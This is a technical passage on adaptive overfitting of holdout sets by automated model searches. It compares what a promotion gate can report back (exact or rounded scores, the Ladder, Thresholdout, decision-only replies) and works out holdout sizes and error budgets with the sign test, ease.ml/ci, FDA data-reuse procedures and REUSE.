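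For 10,000 items, *n*² is 100 million, but a gate can't be relied on for anywhere near that many steps. The theorems allow a fixed error, such as 10 points, and ignore constant factors, whereas a gate usually has to detect differences of a point or less. *A Minimax Theory for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2016) gives a more useful rate for a related setting. Over *k* adaptive steps, even the best way of releasing answers multiplies the worst-case squared error by about √*k*, so the error itself grows by a factor of about the fourth root of *k*. After 1,000 steps that factor is 5.6, which would turn a standard error of 0.5 points into about 3 points. The majority vote gains 10 points from exact scores in the same number of steps. At *k* = *n*², the error no longer shrinks as *n* grows, which matches the limit Steinke and Ullman proved.

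The proofs describe an analyst who works out which items are in the holdout set. Hardt and Ullman use a fingerprinting code, which publishers can use to trace pirated films. Each customer's copy has its own pattern of marks, so a pirated copy identifies at least one of the pirates even if several mixed their copies. In the proof, the holdout items correspond to the pirates and the reported averages to the pirated copy. About *n*² queries identify one item. The analyst excludes that item from later queries and repeats the process until nearly all items are known, using about *n*³ queries in total. The analyst can then easily find a query that cannot be answered correctly from the few remaining items. Steinke and Ullman find all the items with about *n*² queries by using a code that adapts as it goes, like a broadcaster who cancels each pirate's subscription as soon as an episode exposes them.

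The results rest on several assumptions:

- One-way functions must exist. These are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.
- The items must have enough features that the number of possible items is far larger than any practical sample. Otherwise the holdout set would closely resemble the population, and every answer would be accurate.
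- The analyst knows the population and hides its queries with encryption, so that the method can read each query only on the items it holds.

The encryption prevents a method from evaluating queries on items outside its sample. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) uses the standard term "natural" for a method whose answers depend only on the results on its own items. An ordinary gate is natural because it scores candidates only on the holdout items. For natural methods, Hardt and Ullman's proof needs no cryptography.

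An analyst who knew the whole population would have little reason to query a gate. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2023) raises this objection and studies a setting where one party chooses the population and a separate analyst, who has no private information about it, asks the queries. The *n*² limit still holds in this setting, under the stronger assumption that public-key cryptography is possible. But the proof uses a population of items with secret keys built into them, unlike a population of photographs or transactions.

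These theorems prove that an analyst who designs each query to expose the holdout items can defeat every efficient method. They don't predict what happens in a normal search for a better model, which might use the same number of queries and reveal almost nothing about the items. Staying below *n*² queries isn't safe either, because that limit is for methods that add noise or otherwise protect the data, and exact scores can fail much earlier.

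### How closely an automated pipeline resembles the worst case

*On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023) explains that theorists assume a hostile analyst because a method that withstands one will withstand any analyst. Practitioners usually reply that real analysts are not hostile. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) reports that this had been the automatic response to pessimistic bounds for years, but that defining what makes ordinary analysts safer had proved hard.

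There is some evidence that people overfit a holdout set less in practice than they could. Blum and Hardt examined a real competition in predicting photo quality, which had 1,785 valid submissions and a public leaderboard based on 3,600 items. On a two-class task of that size, a majority vote of random guesses could add about 21 points to the public score, but the competition's public and private scores mostly differed by no more than ordinary sampling error. Blum and Hardt suggest that many analysts use the holdout set only to check whether a new model is well above the previous best. That would reveal very little about the holdout set, and it is roughly what their own leaderboard method, the Ladder, enforces. An automated pipeline may behave differently from these analysts.

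The length of a run matters because the inflation depends on *k*/*n*. One run in Sun and colleagues' experiments could score 1,600 candidates. With 10,000 items, a majority vote of that many random guesses would gain more than 12 points. Halving that gain would take about four times as many items or a quarter as many candidates.

Exact scores make each test more informative. If two candidates differ on a single item, the difference between their exact scores shows which one was right, so the search could learn one label per test. Rounding scores to the nearest tenth of a point would usually prevent this but would barely affect the majority vote. Blum and Hardt prove that the √(*k*/*n*) growth persists as long as the reported scores are within about 1/√*n* of the exact ones, which is one percentage point for 10,000 items.

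A pipeline also comes closer to the worst case when it builds new candidates from old ones that scored well. It might average the weights of the top ten models, let the best 50 vote, or merge the highest-scoring sets of instructions into one. These are often sensible ways to get a better model, and an ensemble poses no special risk if its members were chosen without looking at the holdout scores. The risk comes from choosing members by their holdout scores and then scoring the ensemble on the same items. Keeping hundreds of small changes, each for a tiny gain in holdout score, accumulates luck in the same way. A search that only picks the best complete model, and never builds on it, stays near the slower √(log *k* / *n*) rate.

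Access to item-level results is worse than any of these. On a two-class task, a list of the items one candidate got wrong reveals every label, so the next candidate could score 100 percent. On other tasks, a search that can read its failures can write a special rule for each one. The formulas for *k* scores no longer apply, because a single test can reveal as much as thousands of scores. A search can easily get this access by accident, for example if the evaluation program writes a detailed log to a folder the search can read.

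## Choosing what the gate reports back

A gate scores every candidate, but it doesn't have to report that score to the search. It can report the exact score, a rounded score, a new score only after clear progress, a score from other data unless that score is misleading, or only whether it promoted the candidate. Reporting less gives the search less to overfit. It can also slow the search, because near misses may look the same as hopeless candidates when the search selects which to build on.

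### Exact and rounded scores

Reporting exact scores protects the holdout set least because it gives the search the most information. On 10,000 items with coin-flip labels, someone who sees exact scores can use them to combine 1,000 random sets of guesses into a majority vote that scores about 60 percent. Competition sites usually respond by limiting submissions and rounding scores. Blum and Hardt report that Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, relied mainly on a submission limit and rounded its scores to five decimal places. An accuracy measured on 10,000 items has at most four decimal places, so rounding it to five would not change it.

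Coarser rounding helps less than one might expect. If the gate rounds to the nearest whole percentage point, about two-thirds of random guesses on the coin-flip task come back as exactly 50, because their scores scatter around 50 percent with a standard error of half a point. The other third come back as 49, 51 or something further out, and these are the most informative about the labels. A majority vote of this third, with the low scorers reversed, reaches about 60.7 percent. This is slightly better than a vote of all 1,000 guesses because it leaves out those that matched the labels at close to chance.

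Rounding scores to the nearest five points would make every set of random guesses come back as 50. On a real task, however, candidate models can usually answer some easy items correctly. Deliberately getting a few of those wrong can put the baseline score on a rounding boundary, such as 87.5 percent, so that each small variation comes back as 85 or 90 by chance. Nobody does this deliberately in an ordinary search, but the current model may happen to score near a boundary.

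Limiting submissions reduces overfitting, since the gain from a majority vote grows with the square root of the number of candidates. But a limit restricts useful experiments as much as harmful ones.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a candidate clearly beats the best score reported so far. The operator chooses a step size η, for example one percentage point. For each candidate, the gate then does the following:

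1. It computes the measured score on the holdout set.
2. If the score beats the last reported score by more than η, it reports the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise it repeats the last reported score.

Suppose the step is one point and the last reported score was 90. The gate reports 90 again for a candidate that scores 90.8 or one that scores 84. It reports 91 for a candidate that scores 91.3, and a later candidate must then score above 92 to change the report. If a change gains ten items out of 10,000 by luck, the reported score stays the same, so the report gives no reason to keep that change over any other.

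The price is that most candidates get no estimate at all. Blum and Hardt accept this by asking for less than earlier theory did. They don't require an accurate estimate for every candidate, which no efficient method can give for much more than *n*² adaptive queries. They require only that, after every submission, the reported score is close to the true performance of the best candidate so far. They call this leaderboard accuracy, and they prove that with a suitable step the Ladder's error is, with high probability, at most of order

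$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

whatever the search does. The number of candidates *k* matters only through its logarithm, whereas with exact scores the error can grow like √*k*. The size of the holdout set helps less than usual, because of the cube root. Halving the error takes about eight times as many items instead of four.

A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, because a step that suits the start of a project will be too large once improvements become small. Blum and Hardt therefore give a parameter-free Ladder. It compares the new candidate with the best one so far on each item and calculates *s*, the standard deviation of the differences. It reports a new score if the candidate beats the best one by more than *s*/√*n*, which is one standard error of the difference. When each item is simply right or wrong, *s* is about √*d*, where *d* is the disagreement rate, the share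 of items on which the two models' results differ. With *d* at 4 percent and 10,000 items, the candidate must score more than 0.2 points higher, or 20 items. The required margin shrinks as the two models' results become more alike.

An operator who uses that rule to decide what to report still needs a stricter one to decide which models to promote. The rule corresponds to a paired test at a significance level of roughly 0.15, so about one in six candidates that are no real improvement would pass a single, independent test. Blum and Hardt call the test mainly heuristic because it ignores both the number of tests and the dependence of later candidates on the data.

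In simulation, the parameter-free Ladder withstood the majority-vote attack well. Blum and Hardt changed the attack to keep only the guesses that produced a new best score, since the rest give almost no information. Each new best makes the next one less likely, so only about log *k* guesses qualify. The reported score of the final vote stayed within the error expected for the best of *k* random guesses.

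Blum and Hardt also replayed the submissions from the photo-quality competition to see what participants would have lost. In the top ten, the submissions ranked 6 and 8 swapped places on the private leaderboard, and those ranked 5 to 7 changed order on the public one. These changes were too small to matter, because the differences between the exact scores were mostly noise. When they compared the leading public submission with each of the next nine on the private data, only those ranked 8 and 9 differed significantly from it after a correction for the number of tests.

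Teams that share a gate but have separate Ladders can pool their results and learn more than any one of them should. Blum and Hardt point out that separate Ladders work only if nobody enters under several names. A promotion gate has a single incumbent, so all the teams can share one Ladder, which avoids the problem.

### Thresholdout

A search usually has data of its own, and it needs the holdout set mainly to find out when that data is misleading it. Thresholdout, a method by Dwork and colleagues, is built on this idea. The search can do whatever it likes with the training set, but it can reach the holdout set only through the following procedure:

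1. The search submits a candidate, or any other quantity between 0 and 1 that can be averaged over items.
2. Thresholdout computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set, and compares the difference with a threshold, such as 0.01, plus some random noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training average, unchanged.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout average plus noise, takes one unit from a fixed budget, and draws new noise for the threshold.
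5. When the budget is gone, it stops answering.

Step 3 reveals only that the training figure was about right, so only candidates that overfit the training data use up the budget. Dwork and colleagues show that the number of candidates can be exponential in *n*, as long as at most about *n*² of them overfit.

The noise works through differential privacy, a technique for protecting people whose records are in a database. A method is differentially private if replacing any single item barely changes the probability of any output. On 10,000 items, replacing one changes the average score by at most 0.01 points. If the noise averages one point in size, the replacement makes no answer more than about 1 percent more likely. A candidate that overfits has to match the quirks of particular items, and it can't do that if the search would have received nearly the same answers with any of those items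 replaced.

The technique suits adaptive searches for two reasons. The small effects of successive answers add up predictably, even when each question depends on earlier answers. Also, anything the search computes from the answers depends no more on the items than the answers do.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout with their analyst who selects among 10,000 noise variables. With ordinary access to the holdout set, this analyst had reached a spurious 63 percent accuracy. A noise variable's correlation with the label typically differs by about 0.014 between two sets of 10,000 examples. This is well below the threshold of 0.04 that they set, so Thresholdout nearly always returned the training value. The analyst learned almost nothing about the holdout set and chose variables using the training data alone.

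A classifier of 500 variables chosen in this way should score about 70 percent on the training set and 50 percent on the holdout set. This gap far exceeds the threshold, so Thresholdout returns the holdout figure with a little noise, and the analyst learns that the classifier is worthless. In another version of the experiment, 20 of the 10,000 variables had a weak but real connection to the label. The analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout, and its reported accuracy stayed close to its accuracy on fresh data.

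Many modern models would exhaust the budget quickly. If a neural network gets 100 percent on its training data and 90 percent on the holdout set, the gap exceeds any reasonable threshold, whether or not the search has overfitted anything. The theorem doesn't require the comparison data to be the training set, so an operator can use a separate development set that the search may score against freely. The method then needs two labelled sets, and uses its budget only when the search has overfitted the development set.

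The proven guarantee is weak at ordinary holdout sizes. With 10,000 items, a budget of ten and noise of one point, it only ensures that a candidate's average on the holdout set is within about 20 points of its true performance. Dwork and colleagues' main theorem also requires the noisy answers to be accurate. With the theorem's constants, keeping answers within five points for 10,000 candidates on the same budget takes more than 80 million items.

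### Reporting only the decision

With decision-only feedback, the gate reports only whether it promoted the candidate. Bertran and colleagues study a version in which the gate returns a single bit, indicating whether the candidate beat the best so far, and stops after a set number of candidates or improvements.

A pass-or-fail reply protects the gate's data only when passes are rare. If about half the candidates passed, a search could gain as much from the gate's decisions as from exact scores. The majority vote of random guesses, for example, uses only whether each guess scored above or below 50 percent. In contrast, 1,000 rejections in a row give a search very little information.

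A counting argument makes this exact. Call the list of replies that a gate gives during a run its transcript. Suppose that the search has settled any random choices in advance, so that each new candidate depends only on the training data and the transcript so far. The argument has four steps:

1. List every transcript the gate could produce.
2. For each transcript, work out which candidate the search would have ended up with. This needs no access to the holdout set, so someone could write down all these candidates before collecting a single holdout item.
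3. Apply the union bound to the whole list, since its candidates don't depend on the holdout data.
4. The model that the gate really promotes must be on the list, so the bound covers it too.

If the list has *N* entries, the margin for the promoted model is therefore √(ln(2*N*/δ) / 2*n*), the same as for *N* candidates fixed in advance.

For decision-only feedback, a transcript is just a record of which candidates the gate promoted. With *k* candidates and at most *m* promotions, the number of transcripts is close to the number of ways of choosing *m* items out of *k*. For 10,000 candidates and ten promotions, that is about 10<sup>33</sup>, and its natural logarithm is only 77. With 10,000 holdout items and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 6.4 points. The same calculation for other limits gives:

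| Most promotions allowed in 10,000 candidates | Margin (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 16.7 |
| 1,000 | 40 |
| No limit | 59 |

With one promotion, the margin is the same as for 10,000 candidates fixed in advance, because the search receives only rejections until that promotion and could have written its whole list of candidates at the start. With no limit on promotions, there are 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible transcripts and the margin is 59 points, which is too wide to be useful.

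The number of promotions affects the margin much more than the number of candidates does. With ten promotions, cutting the run from 10,000 candidates to 1,000 lowers the margin only from 6.4 to 5.4 points. For a model that scores around 90 percent, Bertran and colleagues' tighter version of the bound reduces the margin from 6.4 points to about 4.2 on the side that matters, where true performance is lower than the score.

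The bound has two conditions that are easy to break. The limits on candidates and promotions must be set before the run starts. An operator who sees seven promotions and then calculates the margin for a limit of seven has used the data to choose the bound. The gate's replies must also be the only way information about the holdout set reaches the search. Bertran and colleagues give two examples of other routes. A language model may have memorised some of the holdout items in its original training, or a downloaded model's training data may have overlapped with them. A dashboard that shows the measured scores to the people steering the search also leaks information about the holdout set.

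The argument works for any yes-or-no rule. Dwork and colleagues use it for SparseValidate, a method that answers any yes-or-no question about the holdout set. A gate can therefore require better overall accuracy, no loss on a list of rare cases and a minimum speed without changing the number of possible transcripts, as long as the search receives only the combined decision.

### Why the Ladder's bound is looser

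The Ladder's guarantee also comes from counting transcripts, which here record which candidates produced a new score and what the scores were. Scores lie between 0 and 100 percent and each new one is at least one step η higher than the last, so there can be at most about 1/η of them. A smaller step allows more reports and so more possible transcripts, which adds an error of order √(1/(η*n*)), ignoring logarithms. A larger step makes the reported score less precise, which adds an error of order η. The two errors are equal when η is about *n*<sup>−1/3</sup>, which is the source of the cube root in the guarantee.

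For 10,000 candidates and 10,000 items, the best step is about 5.5 points, and the theorem then gives a margin of about 17 points. With a step of one point, the margin is about 29 points.

Much of this comes from letting the score start anywhere and climb to 100 percent. If the incumbent already scores 90 percent and each promotion requires a gain of at least one point, the gate can report at most ten new scores. Counting the transcripts possible under these limits gives a margin of about 7.5 points, including one point for the step itself. So once the search knows which candidates the gate promoted, their scores to the nearest point reveal very little more. Reporting the exact score at each promotion would require a larger margin, about 8 points even before adding the step. Reporting a score for each of the thousands of rejected candidates would increase the margin much more.

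### What such loose guarantees are worth

A margin of 6.4 points is too wide to confirm that a rise from 90 to 91 percent was real. It limits the overfitting that any search could cause, including one designed to attack the gate, and ordinary searches probably cause far less. In Bertran and colleagues' runs with AI agents, the gap between the scores on reused and separate data was at most 1.9 points and always within the calculated margin.

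The bounds are still useful for comparing designs before a run. For example, raising the limit on promotions from ten to 100 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another ten points, whereas allowing ten times as many candidates lowers it by about one. An operator can use the same formula to choose the size of the holdout set and the error budget, which is the total chance of a false promotion they will accept over a run.

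They also help diagnose failures. Suppose a decision-only gate promotes ten models from 10,000 candidates, and the last of them scores 12 points lower on fresh data than on the holdout set. Adaptive overfitting through the gate's replies is very unlikely to explain the whole drop. The operator should look for a change in the population or a leak that bypasses the gate.

### Leaks through the Ladder, and repairs

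When the gate reports a new best score, the search can identify exactly which change produced it. Chaibub Neto and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this. They simulated 120 examples with 1,000 variables unrelated to the outcome, and used only about 40 of the examples to compute leaderboard scores. The attack submits a separate model for each variable and keeps the variable that produced the last improvement in the Ladder's reported score. It then submits models that pair that variable with each of the others, keeps the pair that produced the last improvement, and continues adding variables this way.

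After ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the model had ten variables and an average squared error of about 0.4 on the leaderboard. Its error on new data should have been about 1, the same as for a model that always predicts the average. A simple majority-style attack had failed against the same Ladder because it combined one lucky variable with many that were not. A stricter test for reporting a new score reduced the overfitting.

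Hiding the score wouldn't have stopped this attack, which requires only a report of when an improvement occurred. The attack worked because the holdout set was so small. With 40 items, the transcript bound gives a margin of 40 points even for a single promotion among 10,000 candidates, and no rule about feedback can make up for that.

LadderBoot, a repair by Chaibub Neto and colleagues, makes the improvements harder to spot. It reports an average over a few bootstrap samples (random redraws of the holdout items, with repeats allowed) instead of the exact best score, so the reported score changes slightly with every submission, whether or not anything has improved. Ten redraws hid the improvements well, but 100 or 1,000 averaged out the noise and exposed them again.

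An attacker can also average out the noise by submitting the same model many times. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest rejecting identical submissions, watching for near copies and capping the total number of submissions. Instead of rejecting identical submissions, a gate can store its reply to each model and repeat it. As a rough guide, they think an organiser who would otherwise allow three submissions per participant might safely allow 30 with the Ladder or 300 with LadderBoot, but they leave the right number as an open question.

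*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes a more general problem. The majority vote works poorly against the Ladder because random guesses soon stop setting new records. A searcher who already knows the answers to some easy items can keep setting records by first answering many of them wrongly, so that the score starts low. Each time the guesses stop setting records, the searcher corrects a few more of the easy answers, which lifts the next batch of guesses above the old record. Hardt calls this the shifted majority attack. The parameter-free Ladder does worse against it than the original because it reports new scores more often.

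Hardt also proved that if a method's reported scores closely match the measured ones, its worst-case error cannot shrink faster than about *n*<sup>−1/3</sup>. Adding noise gets around this limit. Hardt's Shaky Ladder adds noise to the candidate's score before the comparison, to the bar, and to any score it reports. Its error shrinks as *n*<sup>−0.4</sup>, so halving the error takes between five and six times as many items instead of eight. The improvement is theoretical at practical sizes, because for 10,000 candidates and 10,000 items, the error bound with the proof's settings is more than 100 points.

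Hardt's simulations suggest that much less noise is enough in practice. Noise of about three standard errors on each score mostly neutralised the majority vote. On 10,000 coin-flip items, that is 1.5 points of noise, which cuts the gain after 1,000 guesses from about 10 points to about 3. The noise only slows the attack, because 10,000 guesses would bring the gain back to 10 points. The noise would also hide most of the improvements a gate is meant to detect. At 90 percent accuracy, three standard errors is 0.9 points, about the size of the gain required in the running example.

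Adding noise to reported scores therefore suits a leaderboard open to strangers better than a promotion gate, where the operator controls what feedback the search receives. For a gate, capping the number of promotions limits the damage from overfitting more efficiently.

The margins in this table are for 10,000 candidates and 10,000 items.

| What the gate reports | Worst case | Cost | Suitable use |
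|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score for every candidate | Random guessing alone can add 29 points on a coin-flip task | None for the search | A development set that never decides promotions, or a list of candidates fixed in advance |
| Rounded score for every candidate | Nearly the same as exact scores | Hides small real gains | Preventing a search from reading single labels, together with a limit on submissions |
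| Ladder | Within about 17 points by the theorem, or 7.5 for a one-point step from 90 percent | No estimate for most candidates | Teams that need to see their progress |
| Ladder with noise | Better growth with *n*, but no useful guarantee at this size | Small gains disappear in the noise, and the gate must catch repeated submissions | Public leaderboards where someone may attack the scores |
| Thresholdout | Within about 20 points, with a budget of ten and one-point noise | A second labelled set, and no answers once the budget is gone | Checking many variables or settings for overfitting |
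| Decision only, at most ten promotions | Within about 6.4 points | The search can't tell a near miss from a failure, and the run ends after ten promotions | Automated gates and unattended searches |
| Decision only, no limit on promotions | No useful guarantee | The search can't tell a near miss from a failure | Gates where promotions are known to be rare, with regular checks on fresh data |

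## Setting the size of the holdout set and the error budget for a run

The 6.4-point margin for a decision-only gate with ten promotions in 10,000 candidates applies to estimates of a model's true performance. The gate only has to establish that the candidate is better than the incumbent, which takes much less data if both models answer the same items. An operator can then set an error limit for the run, such as a 95 percent probability of no false promotions, and calculate how many items are needed to meet it.

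### The paired comparison and the sign test

In a paired comparison, items that both models get right or both get wrong don't help to show which model is better. The gate therefore counts only the *M* items on which their results differ, and the number *W* of these that the candidate gets right. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, its chance of winning each of the *M* items is at most one half, as with a coin toss. The sign test calculates the chance of at least *W* heads in *M* tosses:

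$$p = \Pr\{\text{Bin}(M, \tfrac{1}{2}) \ge W\}$$

The gate promotes the candidate if *p* is below the error allowed for this test. The calculation is exact for any holdout size, provided the candidate does not depend on the holdout items.

Suppose the incumbent gets 9,000 of 10,000 items right and the candidate gets 9,100. The strength of the evidence depends on the disagreement rate *d*.

| Disagreement rate | Only the candidate is right | Only the incumbent is right | Chance of such a lead by luck |
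|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 50 | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| 5% | 300 | 200 | 4 in a million |
| 10% | 550 | 450 | 9 in 10,000 |
| 19% | 1,000 | 900 | 12 in 1,000 |

The measured scores are 90 and 91 percent in every row, so the candidate always leads by 100 items. The random scatter in that lead is about √*M* items, so it grows as the models differ on more items. As a share of the holdout set, the standard error of the lead is about √(*d*/*n*). Accuracy affects this error only by limiting *d*. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time can differ on at most 20 percent of items. If their errors were unrelated, they would differ on about 18 percent, and a paired comparison would be no more precise than scoring each model on a separate set of 10,000 items.

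A strict gate also requires a minimum number of items on which the two models' results differ. If the gate allows an error probability of 5 in a million per test, a candidate that wins 17 items and loses none still fails, because the chance of 17 heads in a row from a fair coin is about 8 in a million.

### From an error budget to a number of items

Suppose the team fixes 10,000 candidates in advance and divides an error budget of 5 percent equally among them, a method known as the Bonferroni correction. The bar is then 4.42 standard errors above zero, the same margin as in the earlier calculation for a fixed bar. If a candidate with a true improvement of Δ is to pass nine times in ten, its expected lead has to be another 1.28 standard errors above the bar. The number of items is then

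$$n \approx \frac{d\,(4.42 + 1.28)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If the disagreement rate *d* is 5 percent and the improvement to detect is one percentage point, testing 10,000 candidates requires about 16,000 items. That is less than four times the 4,300 or so needed for a single test at the 5 percent level. The disagreement rate also has a large effect. For 10,000 candidates, the requirement is about 6,500 items when *d* is 2 percent and about 58,000 when it is 18 percent. An operator can estimate *d* from past candidates before collecting any new data.

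Dividing the error budget equally requires knowing the number of tests in advance. If every test uses the same strict error level instead, the worst-case chance of a false pass still grows with each test and eventually exceeds the budget. At an error of 0.5 percent per test, *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) puts that chance above one half after 139 updates. The budget holds if each test gets a share and the shares never add up to more than the whole. For example, test number *t* can receive the fraction 1/[*t*(*t* + 1)], which gives one half, one sixth, one twelfth and so on. Over an endless run, these fractions add up to 1.

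In an adaptive search, the error budget must also cover candidates that the search might have submitted. Three published procedures do this in different ways.

### ease.ml/ci: a set size for each kind of feedback

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, describe a system that calculates the size of the holdout set from a short script. The operator writes a condition that each new model must meet, a tolerance, a reliability such as 99.99 percent, and the number of tests the set must support. The operator also chooses what developers learn:

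- With no feedback, the system sends each result to someone outside the development team. The error budget is divided by the number of tests *H*.
- With full feedback, developers learn at once whether each model passed. There are up to 2<sup>*H*</sup> possible sequences of results, so the budget is divided by 2<sup>*H*</sup>.
- In the hybrid setting, developers learn every result, but the system asks for a new holdout set as soon as a model passes. Until then they have seen only failures, so the budget is divided by *H*, as if there were no feedback.

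The basic version uses Hoeffding's inequality. For 32 tests at 99.99 percent reliability, it requires these numbers of labelled items:

| Tolerance | Score above a fixed bar, no feedback | Score above a fixed bar, full feedback | New model better than old, no feedback | New model better than old, full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2,536 | 6,279 | 10,696 | 25,668 |
| 2.5 points | 10,141 | 25,113 | 42,782 | 102,670 |
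| 1 point | 63,381 | 156,956 | 267,385 | 641,684 |

Comparing two models takes about four times as many items as checking one against a fixed bar, because the basic version estimates the two accuracies separately and allows each only half the tolerance. Full feedback takes about two and a half times as many items as no feedback, but far fewer than a new set for each of the 32 models, which would take about 2 million items for a fixed bar and a one-point tolerance. Renggli and colleagues found that many of their users could supply 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 tests, which two to four engineers can produce in a day at two seconds per label. By that standard, none of the one-point comparisons in the table is practical.

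They reduce the numbers by using the disagreement rate. If the condition also requires that the new model change at most a share *d* of the old one's predictions, a sharper inequality applies. For a tolerance ε that is small compared with *d*, an error budget α and no feedback, it needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2d\,\ln(4H/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

With *d* at 10 percent, 32 tests with a one-point tolerance require about 29,000 items without feedback and 67,000 with full feedback, about a tenth of what the basic version requires. A limit of 10 percent is reasonable for small updates, since even five well-known image classifiers developed over several years, from AlexNet to ResNet, differed in correctness on at most 25 percent of ImageNet's test items.

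Comparing two models' predictions requires no labels, so an operator can measure how often they differ using plentiful unlabelled data. This rate is at least *d*, and can be higher because two models can give different wrong answers. Only the items with different predictions need labels. Without a correction for repeated tests, a single test with *d* at 10 percent needs 2,188 labels, or about three hours' work at five seconds each. The full-feedback correction for 32 tests raises this to about 6,800 labels. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) notes that when people label each model version's response separately, the labels for the previous version remain usable, so later rounds need fewer new labels.

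Renggli and colleagues tested the system on eight successive models that a team had entered in a competition to classify emotions in text, using 5,509 test items. Without feedback, Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 items for a two-point tolerance at 99.8 percent reliability. The 5,509 items were enough because successive models differed on no more than 10 percent of predictions. With full feedback, the same items supported a tolerance of 2.2 points. Under all three conditions they tried, the system ended with the seventh model in service, not the eighth, a choice consistent with the models' test accuracy.

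Full feedback requires too many holdout items for automated search. For 10,000 tests with *d* at 10 percent, a one-point tolerance and 99.99 percent reliability, it would require about 14 million items, because the 2<sup>*H*</sup> count includes sequences in which thousands of candidates pass. The hybrid setting would require about 41,000, but the operator has to supply a new set after the first promotion.

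### Recycling the error budget after an approval

Regulators of medical software face a similar problem with smaller datasets. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a way for manufacturers to update machine-learning software in medical devices after approval, but test data from patients is expensive. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, several of them from the FDA, look for a gate that can approve more good updates using a few hundred test cases. The developer learns only whether the gate approved each update.

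With 15 updates, the gate might have to make any of 32,767 comparisons, depending on the order of approvals and rejections. Dividing a 10 percent error budget equally among them would allow each an error rate of about 3 in a million. Feng and colleagues improve on this by reallocating the budget as results come in. For example, if a 5 percent budget is split equally between two tests and the gate approves the first update, it can test the second at the full 5 percent instead of 2.5 percent.

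This is safe because the promise is about whether the whole run contains any false approval. If the first approval was false, the promise is already broken, and a second false approval makes no difference. If the first approval was correct, that test could not have produced a false approval, so its share is still available. A rejection does not return its share, because a bad update had a chance to pass. The developer must set the initial shares in advance, and should give larger ones to the sequences of decisions that seem more likely.

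Their other improvement uses the similarity of successive models. If an update fails and the next one is nearly identical, testing the second adds little to the chance that a bad update passes by luck, so it needs little extra error budget. One of their procedures applies this to each run of rejections that follows an approval. Another asks the developer to specify in advance exactly how they would update the model without seeing any test results, for example by retraining on all the data collected so far. The gate secretly scores these planned models as well, which uses part of the budget. The closer the real updates are to the planned ones, the less extra budget they need. If the developer follows the plan exactly, the gate corrects for roughly 15 tests instead of 32,767.

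Feng and colleagues first tested whether the procedures prevent false approvals. They started from the best possible model, so no update could improve it, and simulated a developer who made 50 changes while trying to fit 100 test cases. A naive gate that tested every update at the 10 percent level approved at least one inferior model in 75 percent of runs. Under this gate, the final model's AUC appeared to have improved by at least 0.02, but it had dropped by 0.025 on average. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative case. The other procedures falsely approved an update in at most 10 percent of runs.

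They then simulated a developer whose updates were mostly good, with 800 test cases and 15 tests. Dividing the budget equally led to two approved updates on average. Recycling raised this to 4.5, and the two procedures that also use similarity raised it to 5 and 5.5. With planned updates, the final model had an average AUC of about 0.80, compared with 0.75 under equal division. Feng and colleagues also used 500 intensive-care admissions to test updates to a model that predicts dangerous drops in blood pressure. The procedures ranked in the same order, with smaller differences.

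Most of the gain came from recycling, and recycling depends on frequent approvals. The simulated models started with little training data, and the developer submitted an update only when it had a good chance of passing. An automated search that tests 10,000 candidates and promotes ten recovers the error budget assigned to only ten tests, so recycling would help it much less.

### REUSE: a budget for every possible history

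REUSE, the procedure of Sun and colleagues, is designed for such searches. In each round, the search submits up to *K* candidates, the gate compares each with the incumbent using the sign test, and the search learns only the decision. Before round *t*, suppose there have been *p* promotions. They could have happened in any *p* of the *t* − 1 earlier rounds, and each could have gone to any of the *K* candidates. This gives the number of possible histories, and each history leads to *K* new comparisons. REUSE therefore gives each comparison the error budget

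$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

where α is the budget for the whole run. The factors *t*(*t* + 1) and (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) divide it among all possible rounds and numbers of promotions, so neither needs a limit in advance. The binomial coefficient and *K*<sup>*p*</sup> count the histories, and the remaining factor of *K* covers the candidates in the current round. The shares for all comparisons in all possible histories add up to at most α. With probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is therefore a real improvement, whatever strategy the search uses.

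As usual, the guarantee requires that the holdout set is a random sample that played no part in development, and that the search receives no information about it except the gate's decisions. A real improvement here means any improvement above zero, so an operator who wants to require a minimum gain needs a different test. Sun and colleagues provide one, which also works for graded scores.

The smallest true improvement that the gate can reliably detect is approximately

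$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2dL}{n}}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2}{\delta_{t,p}}$$

*L* measures how much evidence the gate demands, and it grows as the budget for each comparison shrinks. The 2 in its definition is there because REUSE spends half of each budget on the sign test and half on estimating how large the improvement is. With 10 candidates a round, α at 5 percent, 10,000 items and *d* at 5 percent, the formula gives:

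| Round | Promotions so far | *L* | Smallest detectable improvement (points) | Items needed to detect one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.4 | 0.9 | 7,400 |
| 100 | 0 | 15.9 | 1.3 | 15,900 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 20.5 | 1.4 | 20,500 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 30.8 | 1.8 | 30,800 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 48.6 | 2.2 | 48,600 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 101.6 | 3.2 | 101,600 |

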